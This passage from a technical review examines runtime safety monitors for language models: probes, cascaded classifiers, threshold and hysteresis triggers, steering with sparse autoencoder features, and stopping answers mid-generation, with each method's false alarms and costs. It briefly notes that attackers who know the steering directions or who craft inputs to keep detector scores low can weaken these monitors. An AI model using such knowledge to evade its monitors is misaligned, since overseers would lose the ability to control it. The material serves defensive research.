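A third approach gave results between those of the first two. Schwarz fitted probes to his own collection of about 4,000 labelled requests, taking into account how much hidden states vary in each direction, as Mahalanobis distance does. With thresholds set on that collection, the probes detected 87% to 97% of the harmful requests in the main set and falsely flagged 13% to 26% of the harmless ones. On the other three sets, detection ranged from 56% to 91% and false alarms from 5% to 14%. He changed the training data, the prompt format and the way of combining tokens all at once, so it is impossible to tell which changes helped.

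Schwarz calls it an "Entanglement Wall" when a probe ranks inputs almost perfectly on broad data but, on the pairs, ranks them much less accurately and has a bad operating point and persistent threshold error. Three of the five probes met all the numerical criteria he had set for this in advance, and the two Qwen probes gave mixed results.

The pairs are not a sample of real requests, so a false alarm rate of 99% does not predict the rate for any deployed system. No second person checked the labels, but an automated judge agreed with 94% of them. The judge found the same form of request in only 72% of pairs, so the pairs are less closely matched than intended. Removing the pairs with disputed labels hardly changed the results.

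The experiment tests trained probes, not entropy or instability, so its error rates don't apply to those measures, but the reasoning about thresholds does. No single threshold can work across topics for any measure whose usual value varies more with topic or phrasing than with harm. Nikolenko and colleagues' entropy measure, for example, failed on harmless prompts phrased like harmful ones. An operator who uses an uncertainty measure should therefore repeat Schwarz's test with it by fixing the threshold and then counting the alarms on legitimate requests about the sensitive topics that real users ask about.

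### Alarms set off by technical vocabulary

A writer asks whether "Neo-Ebola" is too close to the name of a real disease to use in a science fiction novel. A probe meant to detect help with biological weapons may flag the question because of that one word, regardless of the rest. The example comes from *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026), which studied why probes that monitor a conversation as it unfolds raise so many false alarms in biology and chemistry.

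The false alarms persisted even though Cunningham and colleagues' training data already included many harmless biology examples, so a shortage of such examples does not seem to explain them. The researchers attribute the false alarms partly to how probes combine scores from different tokens. Using the highest score, or an average weighted towards the highest scores, lets a few words decide the outcome, and the names of pathogens occur in both harmful conversations and laboratory work.

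Their alternative first averages the raw scores over each window of 16 tokens, as Cunningham and colleagues do. During training, it then takes the mean of the eight highest window averages as the score for the conversation:

$$z_{\text{seq}}=\frac{1}{8}\sum_{t\in\mathcal T}\bar z_t$$

Here $\bar z_t$ is the average of the window ending at token $t$, and $\mathcal T$ contains the eight highest-scoring windows. A second term in the training rule penalises variation among the high-scoring windows of harmless conversations to discourage isolated spikes. Also applying this penalty to harmful conversations mostly reduced the benefit, probably because their harmful parts can be far apart.

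He and colleagues describe this as requiring several pieces of evidence, but the formula does not require them. Because the windows overlap, a single token belongs to 16 of them and can raise all eight of the highest by itself. The method may still make the probe learn broader cues, but this would have to be tested.

Tests with Llama-3.1-8B on two biology collections were encouraging, mainly at low false alarm rates. Compared with Cunningham and colleagues' method, AUROC rose only from 0.974 to 0.982, but a version restricted to false alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%, with more weight on the lower ones, rose from 0.654 to 0.822. The paper also reports a 35.55% gain in detection at a false alarm rate of 1%. This probably means percentage points, since the 16.80% gain it reports for the restricted AUROC is the difference between 0.654 and 0.822.

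To isolate the effect of vocabulary, He and colleagues combined 64 sensitive biological terms with 12 harmless contexts, such as crossword clues, typing corrections and questions about the origin of a word. One language model wrote a prompt for each combination, another rated how suspicious each prompt looked, and the 448 rated clearly innocent formed the test. All the probes had lower AUROCs on these prompts than on the main biology collections, and so did a language model fine-tuned as a classifier, so the problem is not limited to small probes. But the new method's lead over the earlier one rose from 0.8 points on the main collections to 1.5 on these prompts with Llama, and from 0.7 to 2.7 with Qwen3-8B. This fits the idea that the new method relies less on single words.

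Some false alarms remained. Most of the probes flagged users who wanted advice on winning *Plague Inc.*, a game in which the player spreads a disease. Long professional conversations full of technical terms also caused false alarms, because suspicious vocabulary recurs often enough in them to meet the requirement for sustained evidence.

The peak of an uncertainty measure could have a similar weakness, since a single rare term may determine it. He et al. did not test such measures.

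### A cheap check followed by a stronger one

A single threshold must be low enough to catch attacks and high enough to spare harmless users. A system can instead run two checks in sequence. The first uses little computation and applies a low threshold to every request, and the second, which is slower and more accurate, examines only the requests that the first has flagged. A false alarm from the first check then causes some extra computation and a short delay instead of a refusal.

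Suppose the first check flags 99% of harmful requests and 10% of benign ones, and the second flags 96% of the harmful requests it receives and 1% of the benign ones. If 1,000 of a million requests are harmful, the first check sends 990 harmful and 99,900 benign requests to the second. The second flags 950 of the harmful requests and raises 999 false alarms, so about 49% of the final alarms are correct. The second check, which takes more compute, runs on only about a tenth of the traffic.

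This works only if the two checks make different mistakes. The benign requests that the first check sends to the second are harder to classify than average, and the second may flag them for the same reasons. If it flags 10% of them instead of 1%, the final number of false alarms rises to 9,990, and only 8.7% of alarms are for harmful requests. The second check also can't catch a harmful request that the first one missed.

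McKenzie and colleagues studied such combinations of a probe and a language model in 2025. Later papers by Cunningham and colleagues and by Kramár and colleagues acknowledge this work and apply the idea to commercial models.

Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on the probe's score. A request passes if its score is below the lower threshold, and the probe alone raises an alarm if the score is above the upper one. Only requests that score in between go to a language model, which classifies them from their text. A score in this middle range means the probe is uncertain whether the request is an attack, which is different from the monitored model being uncertain about the next word.

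The probe and the language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had different weaknesses. The probe missed 42% of attacks rewritten as stories, while Flash missed 21%. For attacks spread over several messages, the probe missed 26% and Flash 14%. But Flash wrongly flagged 14% of short harmless security questions, about twice the probe's rate. Sending about 8% of requests to Flash gave a lower weighted error than either classifier alone. According to the paper, a combination can beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost. Most of the error bars overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy. Google has since deployed cyberattack probes in Gemini that draw on these findings.

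Anthropic's system never refuses on the basis of the probe alone. Cunningham and colleagues describe four versions of the system, all of which monitor conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first checks the request and the answer separately. The second uses a language model to read them together. The third runs a smaller language model before that one, and the fourth replaces the smaller model with a linear probe on the hidden states of all layers. Testers tried to get round each version. A "serious failure" here means an attack that drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

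| Version | Computation, relative to the oldest | Refusals in real traffic | Serious failures per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request and answer checked separately | 100% | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| One language model reads both | 150% | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Small model, then larger model | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Probe, then language model | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.005 |

The third version combines the two simple threshold rules. Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks, and the second to flag 0.1% of ordinary conversations when used alone. About 10% of the traffic reached the second check. A newer version of the larger model had already cut the computation to a third, so this arrangement accounts for only part of the saving.

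A probe takes almost no compute to run, so the second check accounts for nearly all of the remaining compute in the fourth version. Anthropic ran this version on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of that traffic to the second check, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal. If the system had refused every conversation the probe escalated at the same threshold, it would have refused about 110 times as many as it flagged.

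For the escalated conversations, the system combines both scores:

$$z=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

On about 7,000 recorded attacks, a weighted average of the probe's and the language model's scores let fewer attacks through than either classifier alone at the same refusal rate. Their scores were also less closely correlated than those of two language models, which supports the explanation that the probe and the language model make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights on the test data, which makes the result look slightly better than it is, but equal weights did nearly as well. The probe alone flagged more harmless scientific requests than the language models did, so the second check matters most for users whose vocabulary causes false alarms.

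The refusal rates come from real traffic and are close to upper limits on the false alarm rate, since some refused conversations may have been harmful. The evidence on misses is weaker because the last version had only one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts. Even if the attempts were independent, the 95% interval for its failure rate would run from 0.0001 to 0.028 per 1,000, which includes the rates of all the other versions. The probe clearly made the system cheaper, but this test does not establish that it also made the system safer. Attackers can weaken any detector by designing inputs that keep its score low, so detection rates measured on existing attacks tend to be too high.

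An uncertainty measure could replace the probe as the first check, since it takes about as little compute. But it would have to miss very few harmful requests while sending only a small part of the traffic to the second check. To send 95% of harmful requests to the second check, the measure with an AUROC of 0.76 would also send 74% of benign ones, which would save only about a quarter of the compute needed to run the second check on everything.

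## What happens after an alarm: refusing, steering or stopping

After an alarm, software can send the case to a second check, refuse, stop or steer. Refusing replaces the answer with a fixed message. Stopping cuts off an answer that the model has already begun, while steering lets the model go on writing but changes its hidden states. These actions differ in how much they inconvenience harmless users and how reliably they prevent harm, so an operator should know which action an alarm will trigger before setting its threshold.

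### Forms of trigger

A trigger converts a risk score $s$ into an action of strength $a$, where 0 means no action and 1 means full strength. An on/off trigger has one threshold $\tau$:

$$a(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s\ge\tau\\ 0 & \text{if } s<\tau\end{cases}$$

A graded trigger increases the strength steadily between two scores, $t_1$ and $t_2$:

$$a(s)=\min\Big(1,\ \max\Big(0,\ \frac{s-t_1}{t_2-t_1}\Big)\Big)$$

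If $t_1$ is 0.3 and $t_2$ is 0.7, a score of 0.5 produces steering at half strength. Grading avoids treating scores of 0.49 and 0.51 as opposites, but it suits only actions that can vary in strength, such as adding a steering vector to a hidden state, and not refusing a request.

A system can also use two thresholds to choose between answering, refusing and an intermediate response, much as in Google's cyberattack monitor. The intermediate response can be a second check or closer monitoring of the answer as the model writes it.

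When the score changes from token to token, using two thresholds can prevent steering from switching on and off rapidly. Suppose the scores at six successive tokens are 0.92, 0.85, 0.93, 0.80, 0.91 and 0.65. A single threshold of 0.9 would turn steering on and off three times. Turning steering on above 0.9 and off only below 0.7 would keep it on for the first five tokens. Engineers call this hysteresis, and thermostats use it for the same reason. Steering makes rapid switching worse because, when it works, it can lower the next score and so turn itself off.

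### Why a cheap second check creates a middle zone

The three-response trigger follows from the costs. Suppose that missing a harmful request costs 100 units and refusing a harmless one costs 1. If the operator can only answer or refuse, the cost rule puts the cut-off at a probability of harm of 1/101, or about 1%. Now add a second check that costs 0.02 units each time it runs, catches 90% of the harmful requests it receives and wrongly refuses 1% of the harmless ones. For a request with probability $p$ of being harmful, the average costs are:

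| Action | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Answer | $100p$ |
| Run the second check | $0.02+10p+0.01(1-p)$ |
| Refuse | $1-p$ |

Answering has the lowest expected loss when $p$ is below 0.03%, running the check does when $p$ is between 0.03% and 8.8%, and refusing does above that. With the check available, the operator should therefore start to act at a probability about 30 times lower than without it, but should refuse outright only at a probability about nine times higher.

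The zone shrinks as the loss from the middle action grows. If the check causes a loss of 0.5 units, perhaps from a long delay, it is worth running only between 0.57% and 4.5%. Above a loss of 0.88 units, the zone disappears. The same calculation applies to steering, where the loss is the damage steering does to a harmless answer. That damage varies a great deal between methods, and the operator has to measure it.

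### Steering with sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Yeon, Cinus and colleagues (2025) built a steering system from such features in *Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering*. For Llama-3-8B, whose hidden states have 4,096 numbers, they trained a dictionary of 65,536 directions at each of four middle layers.

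Their change to the usual training is a penalty that depends on which numbers in the hidden state tend to be active on the same prompts. For each direction $f$, it adds

$$\sum_{m<n}a_{mn}\Big(\frac{f_m}{\sqrt{k_m}}-\frac{f_n}{\sqrt{k_n}}\Big)^2$$

Here $f_m$ is the direction's weight on position $m$ in the hidden state, the link $a_{mn}$ measures how similarly positions $m$ and $n$ behave across prompts, and $k_m$ is the sum of $m$'s links. The penalty is large when two closely linked positions get different weights. It is meant to stop training from splitting a diffuse behaviour such as refusal among many weakly related features.

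Most of the directions have nothing to do with safety. Yeon and colleagues rated them on smoothness under this penalty, on how well they predict harmfulness, and on what happened when they steered the model with each one. This last rating is the fall in harmful answers minus the share of harmless prompts that the model refused. They kept about 5,200 directions, or 2% of the total. When steering is on, the software changes each hidden state $h$ to

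$$h-\alpha_0\sum_i w_i\,\delta_i\cos(h,d_i)\,d_i$$

where $d_i$ is a direction of length 1, $w_i$ is its weight, $\delta_i$ is the sign that worked better in validation, and $\alpha_0$ sets the overall strength.

A classifier estimates the risk of each prompt from the features. If the risk is below 0.30, the model answers normally. If it is 0.65 or above, the user gets a fixed refusal instead of a generated answer. For risks in between, the classifier scores every token of the answer. Steering starts after two scores above 0.9 and ends after three below 0.7.

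Yeon and colleagues tested several pairs of thresholds for the prompt. The safety figures come from an early tuning measure and are comparable only within this table. The other columns give scores on TriviaQA (trivia questions) and GSM8K (math problems).

| Lower and upper threshold | Safety | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.50 | 88% | 61% | 63% |
| 0.30, 0.65 | 83% | 70% | 74% |
| 0.60, 0.80 | 73% | 72% | 75% |
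| 0.80, 0.90 | 61% | 74% | 78% |

Lowering the upper threshold from 0.65 to 0.50 raises safety by five points and lowers trivia performance by nine. The change affects only prompts that score between 0.50 and 0.65, which now get a refusal instead of a monitored answer, so at least 9% of the trivia questions must score in that narrow range. This is hard to reconcile with another of the paper's results, in which harmless prompts cluster near 0 and harmful ones near 1. The classifier evidently gave middling scores to many ordinary questions, and refusing those questions loses correct answers.

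Lowering the thresholds for individual tokens from 0.7 and 0.9 to 0.5 and 0.7 reduced safety to 69%, while raising them to 0.85 and 0.95 increased it to 87% but reduced trivia accuracy to 62%. Higher thresholds should have the opposite effect, because they should make steering start later and end sooner. The paper suggests that steering fails to turn off cleanly at the highest setting. But by the paper's own rule, steering ends when the score falls below the lower threshold, and a score falls below 0.85 more easily than below 0.7. The pattern remains unexplained, so raising a threshold may not always reduce intervention.

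In tests of steering strength, raising $\alpha_0$ from 1.0 to 2.5 increased safety from 54% to 83% and lowered the trivia score by one point. Raising it again to 4.0 added only five more points of safety and lowered the trivia score by nine. Because weak steering had little effect, a graded trigger that applies half strength to a doubtful case may achieve much less than half the benefit.

### What the gates contribute

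The next table compares versions of the system on the harmful and harmless requests in JailbreakBench.

| Version | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2.6% | 10.8% | 74.6% | 79.4% |
| Steering at every token | 73.1% | 11.4% | 62.6% | 65.7% |
| Prompt thresholds only | 78.3% | 8.4% | 69.1% | 72.6% |
| Prompt and token thresholds | 84.6% | 5.7% | 70.4% | 74.7% |

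The model refuses so few harmful requests because it is a base model without safety training. It refuses harmless requests four times as often, which suggests that the labels, produced by another language model, are somewhat noisy.

Steering clearly has an effect of its own, since applying it everywhere raised refusals of harmful requests from 2.6% to 73.1%. It also lowered scores by 12 points on trivia and 14 on mathematics. The full system reduced these losses to about four and five points.

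It is harder to tell how much of the improvement in refusals comes from steering at the right moments. The full system refuses the highest-scoring prompts with a fixed message, but the version that steers at every token has no such message. If most harmful prompts score near 1, the full system refuses them without any steering.

In their main comparison, Yeon and colleagues subtract the refusal rate on harmless requests from the rate on harmful ones. The difference was 58.8 points with an ordinary sparse autoencoder and 78.9 with the graph penalty. They attribute the gain to better steering directions, but the risk classifier uses the same autoencoder's features, so the penalty may have improved the alarm, the steering or both. Running the old classifier with the new directions, and vice versa, would separate the two effects.

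Attackers can also target the whole system. The system refused 86.9% of harmful requests when attackers optimised a suffix against the model alone, but 51.9% when they also knew the steering directions and thresholds.

### Opening the gate under a false alarm budget

Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *REINS*, also steer with sparse autoencoder features but choose the threshold differently. They wrote 900 harmful requests disguised as ordinary tasks, each with a harmless counterpart, and kept a third of them for testing. Their steering sets to zero the features that support the harmful answer the model was about to give and strengthens features active when the model refuses. To find the features to set to zero, the software lets the model begin a hidden, unsteered answer and traces which features contributed to its first words. This takes extra computation for every prompt, which is one reason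 to steer only when necessary.

REINS-Gate is an on/off trigger that decides whether to steer the model. It averages the prompt's features over all tokens and measures how closely the average aligns with the direction that separates harmful from harmless calibration prompts. Its threshold is the one that opens the gate for the most harmful prompts while keeping the false alarm rate, the share of harmless prompts that open it, below 10%.

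A budget of 10% would be far too high for refusals. Whether it is acceptable for steering depends on how often needless steering changes the model's answers. Ding and colleagues measured this on 100 exam questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA by comparing the model's answers with and without steering. The table gives their results for Qwen3.5-4B-Base.

| | No steering | Steering on every prompt | Steering with REINS-Gate |
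|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to disguised requests | 90.3% | 26.3% | 26.7% |
| Explicit refusals of disguised requests | 3.7% | 63.7% | 62.7% |
| Exam answers that changed | 0% | 26.4% | 0.1% |
| Accuracy on MMLU-Pro | 50.0% | 45.4% | 49.9% |
| Accuracy on GPQA | 40.0% | 35.1% | 40.0% |

Constant steering changed more than a quarter of the answers but lowered accuracy by only about five points. Many of the changes must have replaced a wrong answer with a right one or another wrong one, so accuracy alone understates how much steering disturbs a model. If the gate opened on a tenth of ordinary questions and steering changed 26.4% of those answers, about 2.6% of all answers would change. The actual figure was far lower because the gate hardly ever opened on exam questions.

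On the test prompts, the gate opened for 99.3% of the disguised harmful requests and 3.5% of the harmless prompts. Both sets resemble the calibration data, and they may differ from each other in more than intent. In the paper's printed example, the harmful request is a 64-word story about a film's crowdfunding campaign, and its harmless counterpart is a single 22-word question. The gate could score well on such pairs partly by detecting an elaborate story.

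Even so, detecting a harmful prompt did not always prevent a harmful answer. The gate opened for about 298 of the 300 harmful test prompts, but the model still gave harmful answers to about 80, nearly all of them after steering had begun. A fixed refusal whenever the gate opened would have blocked about 298 of the 300.

Steering could still be the better action if it gave useful answers when harmless prompts open the gate by mistake, but Ding and colleagues report that constant steering made the model refuse more of the harmless counterparts to harmful prompts. The gate kept these refusals close to the unsteered level, but it did so by not steering most of the harmless prompts.

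### Letting entropy move the threshold

In these two systems, the trigger depends on a learned score for harm. *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Alvi, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) adds uncertainty as a factor in the decision to intervene. It addresses a different problem, in which models describing images name objects that are not there, so its results don't show that the method would help with harmful requests.

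One steering method first computes a direction $v$ in the hidden state that represents reliance on the image, by comparing the states for the same correct answer with the image visible and masked. The risk at each token is $R_t=-\cos(h_t,v)$, which is high when the state points away from the image direction. If $R_t$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the software adds a fixed multiple of $v$ to the state. For the model LLaVA-1.5-7B, $\tau$ is −0.094, and the risk exceeds this threshold for 20% of the states behind correct answers.

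Entropy then lowers this threshold:

$$\tau_t=\tau-w\,\hat e_t\,|\tau|$$

Here $\hat e_t$ is the entropy of the model's previous next-token distribution, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $w$ is 0.5. The software uses the previous distribution because it decides whether to steer before the model has computed the current one. The threshold stays at −0.094 when the model is confident and falls to −0.141 when it is very uncertain, so a token with a risk of −0.12 gets steering only in the second case. The formula uses the absolute value of $\tau$ because $\tau$ is negative. Multiplying $\tau$ by $1-w\hat e_t$ would raise the threshold to −0.047 when the model is very uncertain, making steering less likely.

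Moving the threshold may look like a new way of combining two measures, but rearranging the condition for steering gives

$$R_t+w\,|\tau|\,\hat e_t>\tau$$

The score is a weighted sum of risk and uncertainty, and its threshold is constant. Uncertainty can add at most 0.047 to the score, so it affects the decision only when the risk is already close to the threshold.

Alvi and colleagues compared the method with two constant thresholds, the original and one low enough to trigger steering about as often as the entropy rule did.

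| Trigger | Tokens with steering | Captions naming an absent object | Named objects that are absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0% | 53.0% | 15.3% |
| Constant threshold | 21.0% | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| Lower constant threshold | 58.2% | 30.5% | 14.0% |
| Threshold moved by entropy | 58.0% | 29.0% | 13.6% |

Steering with the original constant threshold reduced faulty captions by 21 points, and the entropy rule reduced them by 24. Lowering the constant threshold achieved half of the extra three-point reduction, so about 1.5 points come from the entropy rule's better timing. Most published tests of triggers don't include a lower constant threshold as a control. Without it, the entropy rule's advantage would have seemed twice as large.

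The results at different lengths support the explanation. The entropy rule beat the original threshold by 0.5 points with a limit of 64 tokens, 1.5 points at 128 and three points at 512. The two rules performed almost identically on yes–no questions, where the first token settles the answer and no earlier entropy exists. On a second model, the entropy rule also beat the constant threshold, by 1.5 points at 512 tokens.

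The size of the gain is uncertain. The paper gives no confidence intervals, and it describes the percentages as averages over ten sets of 500 images, which would make them multiples of 0.02%. But every published share of faulty captions is a multiple of 0.5%. That could be due to rounding, or the comparison may have used only 200 captions. If it used 200, the 1.5-point gain from timing amounts to three captions.

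The rule also responds less finely to uncertainty than the formula suggests. About 72% of the tokens in long captions have an entropy above the top of the rescaled range, so their $\hat e_t$ is 1. The range comes from a calibration set of short, confident answers, which don't resemble long captions. Estimating it from captions instead reduced the share of faulty captions slightly further, to 28.5%, while steering at fewer tokens.

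### Stopping an answer that has begun

A disguised request may look harmless until the model starts to answer it. In *TrajGuard*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) followed the hidden states of several models as they responded to jailbreaks. At the end of the prompt, the states often lay among those of benign requests. As the models wrote out harmful instructions, the states drifted towards those of openly harmful requests. In Vicuna-7B this happened almost at once, but Llama-2-7B wrote more than 37 tokens on average before the change.

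TrajGuard measures the drift at eight layers. For each token, it computes

$$r_t=d_B(h_t)-d_M(h_t)$$

where $d_B$ and $d_M$ are squared Mahalanobis distances from the centres of 8,000 benign and 10,000 harmful instructions. A positive value means that the state is closer to the harmful centre. The method averages the values over eight tokens, leaving out extremes, then averages over the layers to get $\bar r_t$. The final score mixes this with the previous score:

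$$p_t=\alpha\,\bar r_t+(1-\alpha)\,p_{t-1}$$

An alarm requires three successive scores at or above the threshold. This keeps isolated spikes from triggering it, which is useful because early instability in an answer often precedes a recovery, but it also delays the alarm. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.3, the threshold is 0.8 and $\bar r_t$ jumps from 0 to 1. The score then takes five tokens to pass the threshold and seven to raise the alarm. Averaging over eight tokens adds further delay.

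Users may have seen the start of a harmful answer by the time the alarm is raised. An operator can prevent this by holding back the latest tokens. Yeon and colleagues measured 208 tokens per second for an unsteered Llama-3-8B. At that speed, a 20-token buffer would delay the display by about a tenth of a second. The buffer only has to cover the time between the first harmful words and the alarm, so a slow drift like Llama-2's isn't a problem in itself if the answer opens with nothing useful to an attacker.

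The alarm pauses the answer, and a language model then classifies the request and the partial answer as safe or unsafe. If it classifies them as unsafe, the answer stops. Otherwise, the software resets the risk score and the answer continues. Without the reset, a harmless answer about a sensitive subject might set off the alarm again at the next token.

The reset also gives an attacker another chance if the judgement is wrong. In the reported tests, the same model writes and judges the answer, so a prompt that misleads it during writing may also mislead it during judging. But the score can rise again after a reset, and the judge then assesses a longer answer whose purpose is harder to hide.

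Liu and colleagues report an average defence rate of 95% across 12 kinds of jailbreak and a false alarm rate below 1.5%. Elsewhere the paper calls the 95% a detection rate, but a defence rate also counts jailbreaks that the model refuses by itself, without the monitor detecting anything. The false alarm rate is more informative than most because 250 of the 450 harmless test prompts come from XSTest. But if the rate counts only blocked answers, it doesn't show how often harmless users had to wait for the judge.

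The monitor adds 5.2 milliseconds per token. The relative slowdown depends on the model and the hardware. It would more than double the time per token at the 208 tokens per second that Yeon and colleagues measured, and add about a third at the 14.3 milliseconds per token that Alvi and colleagues report for their setup. *AERIC* (2026), another method that monitors answers as a model writes them, reports an added delay of 2.3%, compared with 79.4% for a separate guard model. Yeon and colleagues' system reduced throughput from 208 to 171 tokens per second, while checking both the prompt and the answer with Llama Guard reduced it to 45.

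Stopping is the safest action when an answer is harmful, but the most disruptive when it is harmless, because the user loses the rest of the text. It also works poorly for ordinary mistakes, where the action has to improve the result. An agent that stops halfway through a task may leave files half edited, and a user with a mathematics problem gets no solution.

### When intervening makes the result worse

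*From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) studies uncertainty as a trigger for intervention in agents, which work through a task in many steps. Uncertainty identified failing runs with an AUROC of up to 0.73. But steering successful runs at a random step lowered their average score by up to 0.32. A false alarm can therefore turn a success into a failure if it triggers steering, but not if it only triggers a second check.

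Suppose a share $q$ of the alarms occur in runs that would otherwise fail. If steering improves a failing run by $g$ on average and damages a successful one by $l$, the average gain per alarm is

$$q\,g-(1-q)\,l$$

If $l$ is 0.32 and steering raises the average score of failing runs by 0.10, steering helps overall only when more than 76% of the alarms are right. With normally distributed detector scores, an AUROC of 0.73 and a false alarm rate of 10%, the detector catches about 34% of failing runs. If half of all runs fail, 77% of the alarms are right, and steering raises the score by an average of only 0.004 per alarm. If a quarter fail, only 53% of the same detector's alarms are right, and steering lowers the score by an average of about 0.10 per alarm.

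A real trigger would steer at uncertain steps rather than at random ones, and the damage there could be smaller or larger. A better detector would help, and so would a gentler intervention. For example, reducing $l$ from 0.32 to 0.05 would lower the required share of correct alarms from 76% to 33%.

Detecting trouble and improving the outcome therefore need separate tests. Most of the studies behind these methods test detection by comparing scores with labels. Testing whether an intervention improves the outcome requires comparing results with and without it. The simplest way is to randomize whether the system intervenes after each alarm and compare the two groups. A third group that gets the same number of interventions at random moments would show whether the timing matters, much as Alvi and colleagues' lower constant threshold did.

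The comparison also has to count broken answers. One of the older steering methods that Ding and colleagues tested reduced harmful answers from 90.3% to 43.7%, but 20.3% of its outputs were empty, repetitive or otherwise unusable. A test for harmful content alone would have counted these as successes.

Such experiments need more data than a detection test because an action may change only a few outcomes. Researchers would need about 1,600 alarms in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the success rate from 50% to 55%.
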